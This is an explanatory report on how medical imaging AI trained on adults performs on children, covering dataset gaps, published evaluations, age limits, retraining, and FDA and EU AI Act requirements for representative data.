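Children make up 3% of PadChest, or about 4,800 images, so they are underrepresented there rather than unseen. But those images cover eighteen years of growth and many diseases. If children also made up 3% of Rafferty and Rajan's 48 PadChest images with a collapsed lung, only one or two of those images would show a child.

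Hua, Heller and colleagues report in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?* that children make up under 2% of patients in public medical imaging datasets. A third of the datasets do not give patients' ages, so nobody can use them to test how a model performs at different ages.

Some commercial tools have no children in their training data, so children are, in the strict sense, an unseen population for them. For example, the Korean company Lunit trained its chest X-ray software on 262,445 images of adults, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025).

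### Why a small child is not a small adult

Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart on the X-ray divided by the width of the chest. A normal ratio is below 50% in adults but below 60% in newborns, according to Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*. Suppose one rule labels a heart enlarged at a ratio of 50% or more for every patient, and another uses 50% for adults and 60% for newborns. The two rules give every adult X-ray the same label, so adult training data cannot show which is right, as with $f$ and $g$ in the mushroom records. They disagree about a healthy newborn with a ratio of 55%, whose heart the first rule would wrongly label enlarged.

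Hua's team trained models on four large public collections of adult X-rays to detect enlarged hearts, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, reports that with all four collections, the models were most likely to wrongly flag the youngest children, especially those under two.

The thymus causes similar errors. This gland behind the breastbone is large in infants and shrinks later, and a model trained only on adults can misclassify its shadow as disease. In one case shown by Shin and colleagues, Lunit's software marked a healthy four-month-old's thymus as a nodule and as consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), with a score of 88 out of 100. A 17-month-old with real pneumonia scored 91, too close for any threshold to usefully separate the two.

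Infants have triangular lungs and a high diaphragm, and small children often move or breathe during the scan. Growing vertebrae can be slightly wedge-shaped, which in an adult would suggest a fracture.

Models can also miss disease. Muringathuparambil and colleagues gave MedGemma, a model that writes answers about medical images, an X-ray of an infant with a large collection of fluid around the heart. The heart's outline was greatly enlarged, but the model reported a normal heart size and clear lungs. This is a single case, and the model was still in development.

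### Twenty studies of adult models on children

The fullest survey is *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers screened 5,642 abstracts from 2014 to June 2025 for studies that ran a tool designed for adults on children's images without retraining it. Twenty studies qualified, and by the reviewers' count all but two found that performance dropped. The table gives some of the results.

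| Task | Measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining lungs on X-rays | Dice | 0.95 | 0.37 under age 2; 0.83 at 2–10; 0.94 at 11–17 |
| Outlining organs on CT (Kumar's model) | Dice, range over organs | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 at ages 0–2 |
| Outlining organs on CT (TotalSegmentator) | Mean Dice | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Outlining stroke damage on brain MRI | Dice, best network | 0.79 | 0.57 |
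| Detecting pneumonia on X-rays | AUC | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Finding lung nodules on CT (FlyerScan) | Sensitivity | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Finding lung nodules on CT (MONAI) | Sensitivity | 95.5% | 53.1% |

If two outlines have the same area, a Dice score of 0.37 means that they share only 37% of it. Scores fell by more than 0.10 for several organs and types of scan, but an average can hide such drops. TotalSegmentator's mean score fell by only 0.08, while its scores for the adrenal glands fell by 40% to 49%.

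Comparisons between adults and children often mix age with other differences. The adult accuracy figure may come from the vendor or from an older paper on patients at another hospital, and most imaging models lose some accuracy in a new hospital. Comparing children of different ages within one study avoids much of this. The lung-outlining model did nearly as well on teenagers as on adults but failed on infants, even though the teenagers' and infants' X-rays came from the same collection. In the studies that compared age groups, models consistently did worst on children aged two or under, which is the best evidence in the review that growth itself affects accuracy.

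The reviewers reported the largest losses in detecting lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer. Sensitivity was 68% to 100% in adults and 26% to 68% in children. Infant anatomy cannot be the cause, because none of the children in these studies was under four, and one group of 30 patients was aged 12 to 18. The smaller size of the children's nodules probably explains much of the loss. In the study of FlyerScan and MONAI, nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults. In the group aged 12 to 18, a commercial tool found 39% of all nodules on thin-slice scans, but 68% when the researchers excluded nodules smaller than the software was designed to detect.

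That study compared MONAI, a deep neural network, with FlyerScan, an older kind of program that relies on features chosen by its designers. MONAI found more nodules in adults but fewer in children. Choosing by adult results would have given a children's hospital the worse program for its patients.

The twenty studies are not all independent. Laborie and colleagues count 16 groups of children, because three studies of spinal fractures share one dataset and two other pairs of studies each share a dataset. Their tables show further overlaps. Both pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, and both studies of organs on CT drew on the same public collection of 359 scans. The two studies of lung outlines also appear to share 161 X-rays. Counting each of these last three pairs once leaves about 13 groups. All the studies were retrospective, and developers may have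 left some poor results unpublished.

### The models that carried over

One of the two exceptions was a commercial program that outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy. When patients lay in a standard position, the quality of its outlines did not differ significantly between adults and 26 children aged 1 to 17. An unfamiliar position did far more harm than an unfamiliar age. In rotated or face-down patients, the Dice score for some organs fell to between 0 and 0.1, in adults as well as children.

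The other was AI-Thyroid, which uses ultrasound images to predict whether a lump in the thyroid gland is cancerous. Its AUC was 0.91 to 0.93 in 128 young patients and 0.92 to 0.94 in earlier studies of adults. The young patients' average age was 15.5, so most were close to adult size.

Both programs are commercial and work on the head or neck. A third result from that region also shows no loss, although the reviewers do not count it as an exception. A program that outlines regions of the brain had a Dice score of 0.82 in children aged two to four, compared with 0.76 or less in adults. These results suggest, but do not establish, that adult models of the head and neck also work on children, whose proportions there might differ less from an adult's in ways that affect the models.

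Two other studies in the review count against that. The networks that outline stroke damage also analysed brain images, and even the best network's score fell from 0.79 to 0.57 in children aged one to four. A different thyroid model kept its sensitivity in patients with a median age of 17.5, but its specificity was 36%, compared with 52% in adults. With so few studies, neither the body part nor the patients' age distinguishes the successes from the failures, and a hospital would have had to test the models to find out which ones worked.

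### Drawing an age limit from data

A test can also show where a tool should stop being used. Shin and colleagues ran Lunit's software on all 2,273 frontal chest X-rays that a Korean hospital took of children over three months in 2021. Lunit intended the software for patients aged 19 or over. The software checked for eight kinds of finding and reported any that scored above 15 out of 100, the vendor's threshold for adults. A paediatric radiologist supplied the correct answers.

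The radiologist found something abnormal on 347 X-rays. The software correctly identified at least one finding on 233 of them, a sensitivity of 67.2%. It also raised 171 false alarms among the other 1,926, for a specificity of 91.1%.

Shin and colleagues next removed heart enlargement from the list of findings, because the normal ratio depends on age. False alarms fell from 171 to 118, but sensitivity also fell slightly, to 65.4%. Of the software's 238 remaining errors, 46% were in babies under one, 21% in one-year-olds and 15% in two-year-olds, but only 2.5% in three-year-olds. They therefore excluded everyone aged two or under, and sensitivity rose to 86.4%.

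The published percentages are precise enough to work out by subtraction how the software did on the children they removed:

| X-rays, without heart enlargement | Number | Abnormal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2,273 | 347 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Over 2 | 1,514 | 132 | 86.4% | 97.9% |
| Aged 2 or under | 759 | 215 | about 53% | about 84% |

The software missed nearly half of the abnormal X-rays in the youngest group. On these figures, a hospital could reasonably allow it only for children aged three and over. This limit would remove most of the errors, but the software would no longer be used on 62% of the abnormal X-rays, because the youngest children were much more likely to have something wrong with them.

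The data support an age limit better than they support the 86.4% figure. Shin and colleagues chose the limit by looking at the errors and then measured the improvement on the same X-rays, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. More importantly, the radiologist saw the software's output before deciding the correct answer. If the radiologist leaned towards the software's answer in doubtful cases, this would have raised its scores at every age.

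Results for a single disease can hide the same age problem. The software found 66 of the 67 collapsed lungs in this study. But in a later, larger study at the same hospital, which Laborie and colleagues include, its sensitivity for collapsed lungs in the youngest children was only 50%. The 67 cases probably included very few children of that age.

### The same software in a German hospital

Agarwal and colleagues tested a later version of Lunit's software in Freiburg on 958 children aged 2 to 14. Their radiologist recorded the findings without relying on the software's output. They left out children under two because their anatomy and diseases differ, so the study comes close to testing the Korean age limit in another country.

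At the adult threshold of 15, the software detected 175 of the 200 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.5%, which is almost the same as in the older Korean children. But its specificity was only 82.3%, so it raised a false alarm for about 18% of the healthy children, compared with 2% in Korea. The Freiburg figures include heart enlargement and two-year-olds, which accounts for part of the difference, and the stricter way of setting the correct answers probably accounts for more.

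Even above the age limit, the model performed worse on younger children. Specificity was 74% in those aged two to six and 90% in those aged seven to 14, with similar sensitivity in both groups. The AUC was also lower in the younger group, at 0.91 compared with 0.96, so changing the threshold could not remove the whole gap.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless looked for a better threshold for all the children together and arrived at 44.5. Specificity rose to 92.4% and sensitivity fell to 80.0%. In numbers of children, false alarms dropped from 134 to about 58, while missed cases rose from 25 to 40. That is about five fewer false alarms for each additional child whose disease the software missed. Agarwal and colleagues describe the new threshold as safer, but that is true only if missing a sick child is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. For a collapsed lung, few doctors would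 agree. (Lunit is among the authors' affiliations, though the paper states that the company had no part in the design or analysis.)

In the later Korean study, researchers lowered thresholds instead of raising them. They set a separate threshold for each finding and reduced three, to 14 for consolidation, 11 for a collapsed lung and 6 for fluid around the lungs. The lower threshold raised sensitivity for collapsed lungs in the youngest children only from 50% to 60%. The two teams were optimising different things, so their thresholds do not contradict each other. But a hospital that wanted a "children's setting" for this software would still need to check any published threshold on its own patients.

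### What training on children recovers

Training on children's images helps far more than adjusting a threshold. Kumar's organ-outlining model, when trained only on adults, scored between 0.07 and 0.65 in the youngest children. A version trained on both adults and children scored at least 0.79 for every organ in every age group, and did as well on adults as the adult-only version. Including adult scans did no harm, since a version trained only on children was no better than the mixed one.

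TotalSegmentator improved in the same way. Researchers either continued training the adult model on children's scans (fine-tuning) or trained a new model on those scans alone, and both methods worked equally well. Scores rose by 47% to 66% for the adrenal glands and by 79% for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine.

A small number of children's scans can be enough to improve a model's performance on children. The brain-outlining program already worked in young children, but further training on scans from about 24 children raised its Dice score from 0.82 to 0.90. The test set had only about six children, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Further training on children's scans alone slightly lowered the program's score on adults, from 0.715 to 0.698, and mixing adult scans back in made this drop smaller.

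Adapting the lung-outlining model to children's lung shapes helped most where the adult model had done worst. Its score rose from 0.37 to 0.86 in children under two, but only from 0.938 to 0.945 in those aged 11 or over. A developer with money to label a few hundred scans should therefore spend most of it on infants. As with the retrained BREEDS networks, this remedy needs labelled examples from the missing group, so it works only once that group is no longer unseen.

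Training on children seems to help even more in pneumonia detection, but the comparison is less fair. On the Guangzhou X-rays, one model trained almost entirely on adults had an AUC of 0.74, while models trained on children had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The models trained on children probably learned from other X-rays in the same collection, so they would have had the advantage of training data that matched the test data in hospital as well as age.

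### What approvals disclose

Doctors usually cannot learn from a tool's approval whether it has worked in children. Laborie and colleagues collect several counts of devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022, only 6 of 196 approved radiology tools were approved specifically for children. A more recent review found that 4 of 213 radiology devices were clearly labelled for use in children, and that most of the others had missing or unclear information.

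A label that includes children is weak evidence that anyone tested the device on them. Brewster and colleagues examined 149 AI devices that had such labels in 2024:

| Data used to validate the device | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Included children | 28 | 18.8% |
| Adults only | 22 | 14.8% |
| No information | 99 | 66.4% |

The true share validated on children could therefore be from 19% to 85%. The 22 devices validated only on adults are more troubling than the 99, because their labels cover children but their reported validation included none.

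Other counts differ mainly because they use different criteria. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, an early version of Hua's study, states that 17% of FDA-approved medical AI devices are labelled for use in children. Microsoft Research cites a 2023 count that also required an open evaluation on children, and only 22 of 692 devices (3%) qualified.

Doctors can use a tool built for adults on a child, and a tool may process children's scans without anyone deciding that it should. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned about triage software, which moves urgent-looking scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If the software misses a serious finding in a child, the scan moves down the queue and treatment starts later, even if the radiologist reads it correctly. Laborie and colleagues found no published study that had measured how often this happens.

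### What the FDA and the EU ask of the data

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what the agency wants to know about training and test data. It defines bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results systematically, and lists age among the characteristics that can define an affected group. The FDA recommends that developers use representative data when they build, test and monitor a device, and that they measure performance separately in subgroups of the intended patients. It also recommends that they collect evidence on whether the device benefits all relevant groups similarly, including different age groups.

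The agency's starting point for testing, quoted by MedTech Dive, is that validation data should sufficiently represent "the intended use (target) population". Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a law firm's summary, adds that developers should describe how they collected and labelled the training and test data and kept the two independent.

These recommendations are not binding. In the draft, "should" means that something is recommended, and developers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance was also not final by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA had put completing the guidance on a second-tier list in the previous fiscal year, and on 1 October moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

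The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as it must for most software that helps diagnose disease from scans. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must also suit the groups of people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. Developers must look for gaps in the data and work out how to deal with them. Article 9 also requires them to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

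As passed in 2024, the Act applies these rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

Neither text sets a number for "sufficiently representative", just as EASA sets none for coverage in aviation. Both require data that represent the developer's declared use. A company that declares its chest X-ray software to be for adults can meet the data requirements without a single child's X-ray. If it adds children to the declared use, it needs data from children, and an average over all ages would not reveal a problem like the one in Korea, where the software's overall accuracy was 89.5% with heart enlargement excluded, but it missed nearly half of the abnormal X-rays in children aged two or under.
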